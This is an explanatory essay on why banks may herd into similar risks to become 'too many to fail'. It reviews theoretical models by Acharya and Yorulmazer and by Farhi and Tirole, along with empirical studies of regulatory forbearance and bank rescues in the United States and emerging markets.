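A bank can become too big to fail by growing or merging. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of bank mergers by María Fabiana Penas and Haluk Unal, in which bondholders gained partly because the merged bank had become too big to fail and could borrow more cheaply. To become one of too many to fail, a bank has to resemble its competitors. If a giant bank were split into three, none of them would be too big to fail, but they would still fail together if they all kept the same kinds of loans.

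Banks can also be too connected to fail. If a bank owes money to many others, its failure may bring down otherwise healthy banks, even if the failed bank isn't especially large. Regulators try to allow for this when they identify systemically important banks, meaning those whose failure could endanger the financial system. The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017) explains that they use five equally weighted measures, only one of which is size.

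A connected bank differs from one of too many in whether the other banks would still have failed if it had survived. The regulator can protect the others by saving a connected bank, because its failure is what would bring them down. Saving one bank does not help the others if they all made the same bad loans.

Firms can make themselves too many to fail by becoming connected. Acharya and Yorulmazer give an example from the early 1990s, when governments in Eastern Europe cut back bank credit and industrial firms ran up huge unpaid bills to each other. In Russia, these bills grew to more than twice total bank credit. Governments in Russia, Romania and Ukraine feared that bad firms would drag down good ones, so they expanded credit. Russia's central bank roughly doubled its direct lending within three months in 1992. Acharya and Yorulmazer think it plausible that the firms let the bills build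 up partly to get a bailout, but firms short of cash would have delayed paying their suppliers anyway.

### Reasons to copy that don't involve a rescue

Even if small banks copy large ones, they may not be hoping for a rescue. *Rational herding in financial economics*, a survey by Devenow and Welch (1996), gives three broad reasons why rational people in financial markets act alike: their payoffs depend directly on what others do, managers want to protect their reputations, and people learn from watching others.

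Small banks may copy large ones because they believe the large banks know more about foreign borrowers, and this explanation is hard to rule out. If it is right, a small bank should copy less as it gains experience. A bank hoping for a rescue would keep copying, particularly when it was close to failing.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that managers imitate each other to protect their reputations in the job market. Raghuram Rajan showed in 1994 how the same concern can affect lending across a whole industry. In his model, as Acharya and Yorulmazer describe it, managers with short horizons hide bad loans, for example by giving insolvent borrowers more time or money. Investors are more forgiving when every bank is doing badly, so banks wait for a shock that hits all their borrowers, then admit their losses and tighten credit together.

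A good test would compare banks run by their owners with banks run by hired managers. Owners have little reason to worry about the job market but a lot to gain from a rescue, so if their banks copied as much, reputation would be a poor explanation. Fund managers who could never expect a rescue provide the opposite test, since copying among them would need another cause. The timing of loss announcements is less useful, because banks would also admit losses together if they expected regulators to be lenient towards a group, as in Mitchell's model.

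Banks may also herd to limit how much their borrowing costs rise when another bank gets into trouble. In *Information Contagion and Bank Herding*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2008) found that these costs rise more when the two banks' loans have less in common beyond the general conditions that affect them both. Banks that herd for this reason are trying to survive together, and a greater risk of failing together is a side effect.

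This motive should be strongest in banks that borrow from uninsured lenders, since insured depositors have little reason to react to bad news. A credible promise to protect all lenders to banks would weaken it, but a promise to keep failing banks open under their existing owners would strengthen the incentive to herd in the hope of a rescue. The response to bad news may also depend on how the banks are linked. *Information Contagion and Systemic Risk*, a theoretical working paper, finds that this kind of contagion makes joint failure more likely when banks hold similar assets, but less likely when the danger comes from money that banks owe each other, because banks then choose much safer portfolios.

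Limited liability means that a bank's owners can't lose more than they put in. Acharya combined this with the assumption that one bank's failure harms the others. A rival's failure then hurts owners whose own bank survives, but doesn't add to the losses of owners whose bank has failed too. Owners therefore prefer that the banks survive or fail together, even if no rescue is possible.

The profits of surviving banks should help to distinguish herding caused by limited liability from herding for a rescue. In the rescue model, a lone survivor gains from its rival's failure, which gives it a reason to be different. If lone survivors usually lose instead, limited liability is enough to make banks herd. Making owners personally liable for their bank's debts would also separate the two motives. It would weaken herding caused by limited liability but make a rescue even more valuable to owners, because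 the rescue would spare them those debts.

These motives can reinforce each other, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. To show that banks copy each other to improve their chances of a rescue, researchers would need to find that copying changes with the likelihood of a rescue, and that other explanations can't account for that change.

### Do rules for giant banks neglect small ones?

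The legal scholars Kress and Turk (2020) argue in *Too Many to Fail: Against Community Bank Deregulation* that American law has concentrated on giant banks and neglected the danger of many small ones failing at once. They apply "too many to fail" to any such simultaneous failures, whether or not regulators spare the banks. They focus mainly on community banks, which generally have less than $10 billion in assets and lend to local households, farms and businesses.

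After the 2008 crisis, Congress imposed its strictest new rules on the largest banks. In 2018, Congress and regulators relaxed capital requirements and supervision for community banks. Kress and Turk expect risky business to move to the banks with the lightest rules. They want Congress to reverse the 2018 changes. They also want regulators to test how the whole community bank sector would cope with a downturn, since examining banks individually can miss shared weaknesses.

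One argument is that small banks are prone to failing together, even when they don't deliberately copy each other, because they specialise in similar loans and have similar funding weaknesses. When trouble comes, their owners may also take money out through special dividends, leaving less to absorb losses.

Between 2008 and 2013, 489 American banks failed, and 480 of them were community banks. Dealing with those 480 cost about $47 billion. The best predictor of a community bank's failure was its lending on commercial property and apartment buildings. Community banks that held more of the kind of home loans that ruined the large banks were more likely to survive. Kress and Turk conclude that a similar wave of community bank failures would have happened even if every large bank had stayed sound. They accept that the large banks' practices contributed to the recession, but point out that earlier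 property crashes happened without those practices. Their conclusion is hard to establish, because the large banks' troubles may have deepened the property slump.

These failures do not clearly fit the bailouts in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. The government resolved all 489 banks instead of keeping them open under their owners. Even at the peak in 2011, only 12% of insured banks were in serious trouble, so many potential buyers remained. But depositors at more than 6,800 banks did get extra protection, through a programme launched in October 2008 that guaranteed deposits beyond the usual insurance limit. Kress and Turk worry that banks now expect the same in the next crisis. That could make deposits cheaper for banks that take risks together, as in Penati and Protopapadakis's model, even if the owners expect to lose everything.

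The best evidence for regulating small banks more lightly comes from Lorenc and Zhang's *The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (2018). They found that stress at the largest 1% of banks significantly reduced American economic growth, and that the effect increased with size. Stress at the top 0.15% did more than three times as much damage as stress at the top 1%. They conclude that rules should become gradually less strict as banks get smaller. This is a strong argument against regulating a local bank like a very large one, but it doesn't address Kress and Turk's point that banks too small to matter individually can matter when hundreds fail at once.

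Better Markets (2026), a campaign group that favours strict financial regulation, also defends community banks, saying that they have lent more than large banks in past recessions because they hold more capital. If so, they may be safer than Kress and Turk suggest, but that would also be a reason not to relax their capital requirements.

In the Jotwell review, Da Lin asks whether small and large banks spread trouble in different ways and so need different rules, but considers the article prescient because of what happened in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was too small to fall automatically under the stricter rules for systemically important banks. Yet two days after it closed, regulators decided they had to protect its uninsured depositors, and those of the even smaller Signature Bank, to prevent wider damage. This supports the view that size thresholds can miss dangerous banks. It is weaker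 evidence about community banks, because Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth largest bank in the country and more than 20 times the size of the largest community bank.

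## What changes with many banks, or when a rescue cannot be aimed?

In the two-bank model, a bank that fails alone is sold, but if both fail, there is a rescue. With ten banks, three or eight might fail, and the two-bank model can't show how many failures it takes to trigger a rescue. It also assumes that the regulator can choose which banks to save, which some tools don't allow. For example, a central bank that cuts interest rates in a crisis helps all borrowers, including firms that are in no trouble.

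### How prices fall as failures mount

In *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) extended their model to any number of banks. The surviving banks now compete to buy the failed ones, but they can spend only the cash they earned in the first period.

Suppose there are ten banks with the same numbers as before. Each survivor has 2 left after repaying its depositors. A failed bank is worth 1.4 to another bank and 0.8 to outsiders. In the two-bank model outsiders could buy every failed bank, but here they have only 3 in total to spend. The regulator auctions all the failed banks together and can sell them in parts.

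If three banks fail, the seven survivors have 14 to spend and need only 4.2 to buy all three at full value. They bid the price up to that value, 1.4 per bank, and make no profit on the purchase. If six fail, the four survivors have 8 between them, so the price can't exceed 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33 per bank. Economists call this cash-in-the-market pricing, because the price depends on how much the buyers can spend rather than on what the assets will earn.

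Let n be the number of banks, k the number that fail, c the cash of each survivor, w the cash of all outsiders together, V the full value of a failed bank and p its value to outsiders. Without any rescue, the price goes through four stages. (The limits in the first column are rounded down to whole banks.)

| Number of failures k | Price of a failed bank | Ten-bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to nc ÷ (c + V) | V | 1.40 for up to five failures |
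| Above that, up to nc ÷ (c + p) | (n − k)c ÷ k | 1.33 for six, 0.86 for seven |
| Above that, up to (nc + w) ÷ (c + p) | p | 0.80 for eight |
| More | [(n − k)c + w] ÷ k | 0.56 for nine, 0.30 for ten |

The first limit comes when the survivors' cash, (n − k)c, no longer covers the full value of the failed banks, kV. The second comes when that cash no longer covers even what outsiders would pay, so outsiders start to buy. The price then stays at 0.8 until the outsiders' money runs out too.

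Acharya and Yorulmazer found a limit on how much more cash surviving banks can raise by selling new shares. Once failed banks sell for less than outside investors think they are worth, those investors can get a bargain by buying the failed banks themselves, so they will buy a survivor's shares only at a similar discount.

### Where rescues begin

The regulator has no reason to step in just because prices fall. With six or seven failures, the survivors buy cheaply but still buy every failed bank, so bankers still run all the loans. With eight failures, the two survivors can afford only five (4 ÷ 0.8). Outsiders would run the other three badly, and the regulator must again weigh that waste against the cost of public money.

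If each unit of public money does harm of 0.25, as before, the regulator rescues every bank that the survivors can't afford. That number is k − (n − k)c/p:

- with eight failures it rescues 3
- with nine it rescues 6.5
- with ten it rescues all 10.

Each extra failure adds 3.5 rescues, because one more bank needs a buyer and a bank that could have bought 2.5 others is lost. The regulator chooses at random which failed banks to rescue, so each one's chance of rescue rises from 38% to 72% and then to 100% as more banks fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer call this a stronger form of the too-many-to-fail problem, since both the number of rescues and each failed bank's chance of rescue increase.

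The high cost of public money does less to prevent rescues with many banks than it did with two. In the two-bank model, a regulator sold everything to outsiders if each unit of public money did more than 0.75 of harm. With ten banks and limited outside cash, the same regulator still rescues 6.25 banks if all ten fail. Outsiders spend all 3 units of their cash whether they buy ten banks at 0.30 each or 3.75 banks at 0.80 each, so the state loses no sale proceeds by rescuing the other 6.25.

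However, more failures don't always lead to more rescues. If raising public money does more harm per unit as the amount grows, a very large bill for insured deposits can make the regulator less willing to give up the proceeds from selling failed banks, so it may rescue fewer of them.

### Would ten banks herd?

Ten banks with independent risks can almost never buy a rival cheaply. Prices drop below full value only when at least six fail, which happens about 0.6% of the time if each has a one-in-five chance of failing. The hope of a bargain, which encouraged two banks to lend to different industries, is therefore worth almost nothing to ten. Owners expect 1.372 from the second period if all ten banks lend to the same industry, and about 1.121 if all ten lend to different ones. The gain from herding is more than twice what it was with two banks. To cancel it, the state would have to take more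 than 99% of each rescued bank, compared with 57% when there were two.

Acharya and Yorulmazer expect herding to be more common where a banking crisis also leaves outside buyers with less money, because the regulator then has to save more banks. As in the two-bank model, herding occurs only if the stake that owners must keep to run a bank well is large enough.

But these comparisons assume that the banks choose jointly. Suppose nine banks lend to the same industry and the tenth considers leaving. If the nine fail and it survives, it can spend its 2 on two and a half banks at 0.8 each and gain 1.5. If it fails while the nine survive, its owners lose the 1.26 they would have received in a joint rescue. The two events are equally likely, so the bank does better by leaving. With these numbers, all ten banks would herd only under an agreement that each had a reason to break.

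The result depends on how much a lone survivor can buy. If each survivor had less than 1.68 in cash instead of 2, no bank would want to leave. Bargains for survivors therefore have little influence on banks when they all differ, because such bargains are rare, but a strong influence when nearly all banks are alike.

### A rescue that helps everyone exposed

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) removes this reward for surviving. In their model, a bank's managers are indispensable to its projects, so a healthy bank has no advantage in taking over a failed one. The paper studies what happens when the main rescue tool is general, such as a low interest rate, a guarantee of many kinds of debt, or central-bank loans against poor collateral.

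In their model, the danger is that banks run short of cash. A bank funds long projects with short-term debt, which it may be unable to renew in a crisis. Before 2007, for example, large banks promised to support off-balance-sheet vehicles that had almost no equity and borrowed for less than a month at a time on average. In January 2007, such borrowing equaled 77% of Citibank's equity and 201% of ABN Amro's.

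A general rescue does almost the same harm however many banks need it. Cheap credit also finances bad projects at firms that were never in difficulty, encourages the next set of banks to borrow more, and reveals that the central bank is willing to give way. The benefit, however, grows with the number and size of the banks in trouble.

In an example with invented numbers, ten banks each choose whether to expose themselves to a crisis. An intervention costs 3 and saves 0.5 for each exposed bank. The authorities would only break even with six exposed banks, so they intervene once seven are exposed. An exposed bank gains 0.2 if the authorities intervene and loses 0.3 if they don't.

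If all ten are exposed, a bank that turns cautious gives up 0.2, because the other nine are enough to trigger the rescue. If none is exposed, a bank that takes the risk alone loses 0.3. Both situations are stable because no bank gains by switching alone. Economists call such choices strategic complements, because taking the risk becomes more attractive to each bank as more of the others take it.

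The banks don't have to agree on anything or see each other's choices. A bank exposes itself if it thinks the chance of a rescue is above 60%, the point where the expected gain (0.6 × 0.2) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 0.3). If all ten think a rescue is that likely, they all expose themselves and are rescued, but if all ten doubt it, none do and no rescue comes. In the two-bank example, each bank could create a shared fate by copying the other. Here the same banks, costs and regulator can produce either outcome, depending on what the banks expect.

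When all ten banks are exposed, they gain a total of 2 from an intervention that costs 3. The authorities still intervene, because doing nothing would cost 5.

Mistakes by a few banks can determine whether there is a rescue. If six banks expose themselves because they misjudge the risk, a seventh can bring about the rescue by exposing itself too, and the remaining three then do the same. Farhi and Tirole point out that their theory can be read as an account of how calculating banks amplify the errors of careless ones.

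The two stable outcomes exist only if the intervention costs more than saving one bank is worth and less than saving all ten is worth, which here means between 0.5 and 5. If it cost less, the authorities would rescue even a lone bank, and if it cost more, they would never intervene.

### The model behind the example

Farhi and Tirole derive both the banks' gains and the authorities' decision. In their baseline model, a bank invests at the start and receives a small safe income at the next date. If there is no crisis, its projects also pay off at that date. In a crisis, every bank must either put in another 1 for each unit of investment or abandon that unit. The units it continues pay off one period later.

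The difficulty is that a bank can promise lenders only part of what its projects will earn, because managers need to keep the rest as an incentive. If it can promise ρ per unit and the interest rate is r, it can borrow ρ/r. It has to find the remaining 1 − ρ/r from its own cash. (Here r is the total repayment on a loan of 1, so r = 1 means no interest and a lower r means a subsidy.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
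|---|---|---|
| A | Own funds of all the banks together | 30 |
| q | Probability of no crisis | 0.6 |
| y | Safe income per unit invested | 0.25 |
| ρ | Later earnings per unit that a bank can promise to lenders | 0.75 |
| g | Value that the authorities place on each unit that continues | 0.35 |
| r | Repayment on a loan of 1 in a crisis, between ρ and 1 | The authorities choose it |
| L(r) | Fixed harm from setting r below 1 | 6 if r is 0.75 |

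If banks keep cash of x per unit for a crisis, they can promise less to their first lenders and so must invest on a smaller scale. Their total investment i is

i = A ÷ [1 − y − qρ + (1 − q)x].

Banks that expect r to stay at 1 keep cash of 0.25 per unit, invest 75, and can continue everything in a crisis. Banks that expect r to fall to 0.75 keep no cash and invest 100, because they will then be able to borrow all they need.

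If the banks kept cash, a rate cut in a crisis would save nothing and do harm, so the authorities leave r at 1. If the banks kept none, all 100 units stop unless r falls to 0.75. The cut preserves something worth 35 to the authorities, costs savers 25 through lower returns, and does a fixed harm of 6, so the authorities gain 4 by making it. They therefore do whatever the banks expected when deciding whether to keep cash.

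For any expected rate r\* to confirm itself, the authorities must not prefer a higher one once the crisis has come. Farhi and Tirole's condition is that, for every r between r\* and 1,

[g − (1 − ρ)] × ρ(1/r\* − 1/r) ÷ (1 − ρ/r) × i(r\*) ≥ L(r\*) − L(r).

The left side is what the authorities lose when more expensive credit forces banks to abandon projects, and the right side is the harm they avoid. For the largest possible cut, r\* = ρ, the condition becomes [g − (1 − ρ)] × A ÷ (1 − y − qρ) ≥ L(ρ). In the example, the left side is 0.10 × 100 = 10 and the right side is 6, so the condition holds. A rate of 1 always satisfies the condition, and so do some rates just below it, because a very small cut does almost no harm.

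The owners' position shows why a single bank goes along with the rest. For example, a bank might have own funds of 3, and its owners might keep 0.5 for every unit that pays off.

| The bank's choice | Owners expect if the authorities cut r | Owners expect if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no cash | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Keep enough cash for a crisis | 4.50 | 3.75 |

A bank does worse when it differs from the others, because a cautious bank among reckless ones holds cash that it turns out not to need, and a reckless bank among cautious ones loses everything in a crisis.

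Averaged over good and bad times, the authorities value the outcome with cautious banks at 26.25 and the one with rescues at 22.6. They could get the better outcome by making a credible promise never to cut rates or by requiring banks to hold enough cash.

### More crisis, less caution

In this model, banks that foresee a severe crisis may borrow more and keep less cash. When a larger share of banks is in trouble, a rescue saves more for the same fixed harm, so expectations of bigger rate cuts can be self-fulfilling. If the interest rate didn't respond to the crisis, these banks would borrow less and keep more cash.

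Farhi and Tirole also let banks choose when to run into trouble, while keeping each bank's total risk the same. The banks all choose the same moments, because credit is cheap only when many banks need it. Standard financial theory predicts that they would choose different moments, because investors should pay more for an asset that does well when others do badly. Which shared moments the banks choose is arbitrary. Splitting large banks into small ones makes no difference, because the total need for cash stays the same.

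A central bank might avoid all this by paying only the banks in trouble. Farhi and Tirole allow for such payments but assume that officials sometimes mistake a healthy bank for a distressed one. Suppose officials misjudge a tenth of healthy banks. If 10 banks in 100 are in distress, they also pay 9 healthy ones and waste nearly half the money. If 80 are in distress, they pay only 2 healthy ones, so direct payments also become better value as more banks fail. In the best rescue, the authorities always cut rates and add direct payments only when the crisis is widespread.

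If officials made no mistakes in aiming rescues, they would rescue every distressed bank, even one that failed alone. Banks would then keep no cash, whatever the others did. Poorly aimed rescues therefore make a bank's safety depend on how many others are in distress, but better aim alone wouldn't make banks careful.

Because expectations matter so much, a central bank has reason to protect its reputation. Farhi and Tirole consider a central banker who might be tough or soft. If the public already thinks the central banker is likely enough to be tough, a soft one will refuse a small rescue to pass for tough. But a soft one will give in when the banks in trouble are large enough in total, so banks can overcome this reluctance if enough of them are in trouble together.

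The weak point is Farhi and Tirole's assumption that healthy banks gain nothing when others fail. In the ten-bank version of Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, that gain was enough to stop banks from herding. Farhi and Tirole acknowledge that they leave it out, and reply that nobody will save cash to buy failed banks if they expect a rescue to leave none for sale. That is convincing for a complete rescue, but in a partial one some banks are still sold cheaply, as when First Citizens bought Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

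### Banks that owe each other money

The banks in both models have no debts to each other. Such debts can make banks want to invest alike even without a rescue. Jackson and Pernoud call this risk matching.

In a version of their example, two banks owe each other 50, and each also owes 100 to a third bank. Each of the two invests in an asset that pays 300 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise. Bankruptcy costs 50, so a failed bank has nothing left to pay its creditors.

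If both succeed, each ends up with 200. If only one succeeds, it ends up with 150 because it never receives the 50 it is owed. The owners of each bank expect 152 if the two banks choose different assets and 160 if they choose the same one. The third bank bears the risk. It owes 100 to outsiders and has an asset of its own, so it survives if that asset pays or if either of the other banks pays. Its chance of failure rises from 0.8% to 4% when the other two choose the same asset.

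Debts between banks can also remove the safer outcome altogether. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks that all expect a tough central bank will stay cautious. But Jackson and Pernoud show that if one bank owes another, and each would be ruined or on the brink of ruin after a bad result on its own investment, at least one bank will want to match another's investment, so they can't all keep independent risks. In some networks every bank ends up with the same investment, and in others banks match only within separate groups.

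Some links between banks weaken a bank's incentive to take the same risks as the others. If a bank's payments pass through a cycle of debts and return to it, its own success may keep its debtors solvent and able to pay it. The bank then has a reason to choose investments that do well when theirs do badly. This requires several conditions at once, including that the bank is deeply involved in the network and receives more from its partners than it pays them. As in Farhi and Tirole's model, surviving banks don't profit from buying failed ones, so this model also lacks one strong reason for banks to take different risks.

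Real banks tend to have links with banks that resemble them. Jackson and Pernoud cite work by Elliott, Georg and Hazell, which found that German banks lend more to banks with portfolios similar to their own. This fits risk matching, but banks may also prefer to lend to those whose business they understand.

More similarity between banks' investments doesn't always mean more failures. Jackson and Pernoud studied a network with a core of commercial banks that all owe each other money, taking the overlap of their risks as given. Suppose there are ten banks, each with a one-in-ten chance of a bad investment, and that a bank with a good investment can withstand up to three defaults by the others. If bad investments always come in threes, three banks fail one time in three, for an average of one failure. If they always come in fours, the four defaults bring down the other six banks, so all ten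 fail one time in four and the average is 2.5. If all ten investments always go bad together, all ten banks fail one time in ten and the average is one again.

Acharya and Yorulmazer's prices for failed banks suggest that each bankruptcy does more damage when more banks fail at once, whereas the calculation above treats the damage as constant. When three banks in ten fail, the other seven can buy them at full value, but when all ten fail, no bank is left to buy any of them.

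## Do regulators spare weak banks in groups, and do banks herd because of it?

The theory makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that regulators treat a failing bank more gently when many others are weak, which they might do even if no banker had counted on it. The second is that bankers copy each other because they expect this treatment, though they also have many other reasons to copy. The first claim is easier to check because takeovers and closures are public, while testing the second requires knowing why bankers made their loans.

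### What governments did in 21 emerging markets

*Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) is the most thorough test of the first claim. It covers the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging markets, including Brazil, India, Russia and Thailand, from the start of 1994 to the end of 2000. The state owned 46 of these 210 banks throughout, and none of those 46 lost its licence. Of the other 164, which were private for at least part of the period, governments took over or closed 40, and other companies acquired 32. At least one large bank failed in 12 of the countries, so the Asian crisis of 1997 can't explain all the failures.

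In 34 of the 40 cases, the government took the bank over and kept it running. Governments revoked licences only in Russia and the Czech Republic. Private owners lose control either way. In this study, a government spares a failing bank when it lets the bank stay open under its owners. This is called forbearance, and it need not involve public money. Brown and Dinç left out emergency loans and other quiet help because governments tend to hide them for fear of starting a run, and there are no reliable records.

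Governments seem to have waited a long time before acting. The banks they took over or closed had equity averaging 4.4% of assets over the study period, compared with 9.3% for the banks that survived. They lost 1.9% of assets a year, while the survivors earned 1.7%. Unless nearly all the losses came in the final year, these banks had been losing money for several years.

To find out whether the wait depended on the health of other banks, Brown and Dinç estimated a hazard rate. This is the rate at which governments intervene, at a given moment, in banks that have lasted until then. Acquisitions complicate the estimate. Once another company buys a weak bank, nobody can observe whether the government would have stepped in. Nor can acquired banks simply count as survivors, since weak banks may be more likely to attract a buyer and regulators have to approve the purchase. The model therefore gives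 each way of leaving the sample its own rate:

λⱼ(t) = bⱼ(t) × exp(βⱼX + μⱼ).

The subscript j stands for either government intervention or acquisition, and bⱼ(t) is the part of the rate that depends only on time. X contains facts about the bank and its country, and βⱼ measures how strongly each one affects the rate. μⱼ covers factors the researchers can't observe. The μ terms for the two outcomes can be related, so a bank that attracts buyers for some unobserved reason may also be more or less likely to face government intervention.

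The most important variable in X is the average capital ratio of the country's other large banks, weighted by their size. This average matters even after the model accounts for the bank's own capital and income, which it shouldn't if regulators judged each bank only on its own condition. The rate of intervention rises by about 15 to 40% as the health of the other banks goes from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Brown and Dinç found no such pattern for acquisitions.

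In a typical year, governments intervened in about 5% of the private banks. If the rate were 5% where other banks were weak, it would be between 5.75% and 7% where they were strong. A bank's owners therefore get some protection when other banks are weak, but far less than in Acharya and Yorulmazer's two-bank model, where owners lose everything if their bank fails alone and keep most of their stake if both fail. The protection was greater for banks that were themselves in poor condition.

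### Could something else explain the pattern?

The state of the economy does not seem to explain this pattern. A recession weakens all banks, but it should also lead to more failures, which would push the result in the opposite direction. The pattern also remained when Brown and Dinç accounted for economic growth, inflation, interest rates, the exchange rate, loans from the International Monetary Fund and whether the country was in a banking crisis.

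They also checked whether they had simply rediscovered too big to fail. Governments were less likely to act against a country's three largest banks, whether Brown and Dinç ranked them by assets, loans, deposits or staff costs. The health of other banks still mattered after they allowed for this. It mattered more for the larger banks in the sample, which makes sense if regulators are short of buyers, because a large bank needs a large buyer. (Acharya and Yorulmazer's claim that small banks are affected more is about the incentive to herd, and every bank in this sample was among its country's ten largest.)

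Regulators might delay because they fear that one bank's failure will bring down the banks that lent to it. If so, they would be slower to act against banks that have borrowed heavily from other banks. Brown and Dinç found no sign of this, but they had only annual figures for loans that often last a single night, and they couldn't see who the lenders were. They also expected that closing a bank rated by Moody's would reveal less news and so be less likely to alarm depositors elsewhere, but they found no difference between rated and unrated banks.

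Regulators were more lenient towards groups of weak banks in countries with a budget deficit above 1.49% of GDP, the median in the sample. This doesn't fit Acharya and Yorulmazer's model well, because a bailout in the model is less attractive when public money is expensive. But a government that is short of money can avoid paying for a clean-up now by not taking over a weak bank. Governments were also less likely to intervene in the second half of an electoral cycle. They seem to have acted more to postpone costs than to compare them and pick the best option, as the model's regulator does.

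One of Brown and Dinç's checks can be read as evidence against their main result. They replaced the date of the government's intervention with the first year in which the bank reported a loss, and again found that it came sooner where other banks were healthy. They took this as confirmation, but regulators don't decide when a bank makes a loss, so part of the pattern may reflect how banks report losses. For example, where the whole system is weak, supervisors may let every bank hide its bad loans for longer. That would still be leniency towards a group, of the kind Mitchell described.

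### Closing the worst banks, or the worst compared with the rest

Regulators can be lenient towards groups of weak banks simply because they judge each bank against the industry average. Kenneth Kasa and Mark Spiegel, whose work Acharya and Yorulmazer summarise, compared two rules for closing banks. An absolute rule closes a bank when its ratio of assets to debts falls below a fixed level. A relative rule closes it when that ratio falls far enough below the industry average.

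Suppose a bank's assets are worth 97% of its debts, and the relative rule closes any bank whose ratio is more than eight points below the average. The bank closes if the average is 108%, which puts it 11 points below, but stays open if the average drops to 100%, which puts it only three points below. Kasa and Spiegel found strong evidence that closures of American commercial banks between 1992 and 1997 followed relative performance.

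Such a rule is defensible, because a bank that does badly while its rivals do well has probably been managed badly, whereas losses at every bank may be bad luck. But the rule also protects any bank that stays close to the average, however low the average goes. A banker who understood this would have a reason to copy other banks even if the regulator had never considered the cost of closing many banks.

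Surveys of past failures cover more countries but give less evidence of why regulators chose a rescue. Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker counted 104 bank failures in 24 countries during the 1980s and early 1990s, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. But these totals don't separate banks that failed alone from banks that failed in groups. If most banks that fail alone are also rescued, banks have less to gain from failing together.

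Glenn Hoggarth, Jack Reidhill and Peter Sinclair distinguished single bank failures from systemic crises in a study of 33 such crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually looked for a private solution, and the losses fell on shareholders, managers and sometimes uninsured creditors. In a systemic crisis, central banks lent freely at first and governments guaranteed banks' debts, usually at a cost to the budget. The authorities liquidated very few banks, and creditors rarely lost money. Mergers came only later, when the authorities restructured the industry.

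This is roughly the switch Acharya and Yorulmazer's model predicts. But systemic crises also differ from single failures in other ways, such as panic among depositors. The survey also has clearer evidence that creditors escape losses than that owners do, and in the model banks herd because their owners escape losses.

### Who was rescued in the United States?

Since 1991, American law has limited how long regulators can wait by requiring "prompt corrective action" against weak banks. Regulators can generally close a bank once its core capital falls below 2% of its assets. Gallemore (2013) explains in *Does bank opacity enable regulatory forbearance?* that they can still let such a bank stay open if it signs an agreement on how it will repair its finances, and that they can influence a bank's accounts so that its capital never falls below the threshold. Regulators announce closures but not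 decisions to wait, so outsiders can only infer forbearance.

Gallemore studied the financial crisis using data on about 7,000 American commercial banks, 258 of which failed between 2007 and 2010. Banks that were slow to recognise losses on their loans were less likely to fail, and by his measure they received more forbearance. The effect was stronger for banks with close ties to other banks and for those with more uninsured deposits. American regulators therefore probably put off some closures. But Gallemore tested whether opaque accounts make it easier to delay closures, not whether regulators waited longer because more banks were weak.

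He does mention that many failures at once could also lead to delay because a regulator with dozens of banks to close can run out of staff as well as buyers. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation closed the Bank of Clark County in 2009, it sent about 80 people to take over the bank, which had 100 employees.

Even so, regulators closed hundreds of small banks after 2008, and the owners lost their banks. This counts against the idea that weak banks are safe just because there are many of them. It counts less against Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, because plenty of healthy banks remained to buy the failed ones. The 258 failures in Gallemore's sample were less than 4% of the banks and were spread over four years.

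Brown and Dinç thought a different part of the same crisis fitted their findings. Regulators arranged a quick resolution for the investment bank Bear Stearns when it got into trouble early in the crisis. By October 2008 the whole industry was in difficulty, and the government approved $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The Treasury used part of this money to buy shares in banks and left their existing owners in place, so this time the owners did benefit. But the recipients included the country's largest banks, which the government might have supported even if few banks had been in trouble. Brown and Dinç themselves warned that it might be too early to draw conclusions.

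In March 2023, the authorities protected the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank but not the shareholders. Neither bank stayed open under its owners, so this was not a bailout, and it gave other bankers no reason to want the same outcome.

Others gained, however. Uninsured depositors learned that they might be safe at a bank whose failure could frighten the customers of similar banks. If they then accept lower interest from such banks, the owners benefit while the bank is still open, as in the models of Penati and Protopapadakis and of Rüffer. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to banks against government bonds at face value, although rising interest rates had pushed many of these bonds' market value below that. Because any bank with similar losses could use the offer, it was a general rescue like the one Farhi and Tirole modelled. It most helped the owners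 of banks that hadn't failed yet.

Only two banks failed, and the authorities acted because they feared what might happen at other banks. The episode is therefore better evidence that regulators protect depositors when a panic threatens than that they spare the owners of banks that fail together.

### Following the big banks into the debt crisis

The usual example of banks herding is their lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. Guttentag and Herring suggested hope of a rescue as one possible reason, and pointed to several things that gave banks a false sense of security. Banks had deposit insurance and could borrow from the central bank in an emergency, and the countries they lent to could expect support from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. This explains why bankers might have felt safe, but it doesn't show that they copied each other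 for that reason.

Arvind Jain and Satyadev Gupta used a Granger causality test to study whether small banks had followed large ones. The test shows whether one group's past behaviour helps to predict what another group does next, beyond what the second group's own past predicts. They found that American regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks. John Barron and Neven Valev later found that small banks followed large banks both in increasing their lending to a country and in withdrawing from it.

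Acharya and Yorulmazer read both studies as support for their view that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd. The order of events fits, but a Granger test can't show why the regional banks followed the large ones. Large banks often arranged loans to developing countries and shared them out among other banks, so regional banks may have come second because of how the loans were sold. Small banks that trusted the large banks' judgement would also have followed them into and out of this lending.

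### Do banks become more alike when they are in trouble?

If banks herd in the hope of a rescue, they should do it most when they are close to failing. Pongsak Luengnaruemitchai and James Wilcox looked for this pattern by comparing the betas of American banks between 1976 and 2001. A beta of 1.2 means that a bank's shares tend to move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. The betas were closer together when banks had little capital, which they attributed to banks seeking "safety in similarity".

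The timing fits the theory well, but share prices reflect what investors expect as well as what banks do. If investors came to expect the government to treat all weak banks alike, the banks' shares would start to move together even if no bank had changed its lending.

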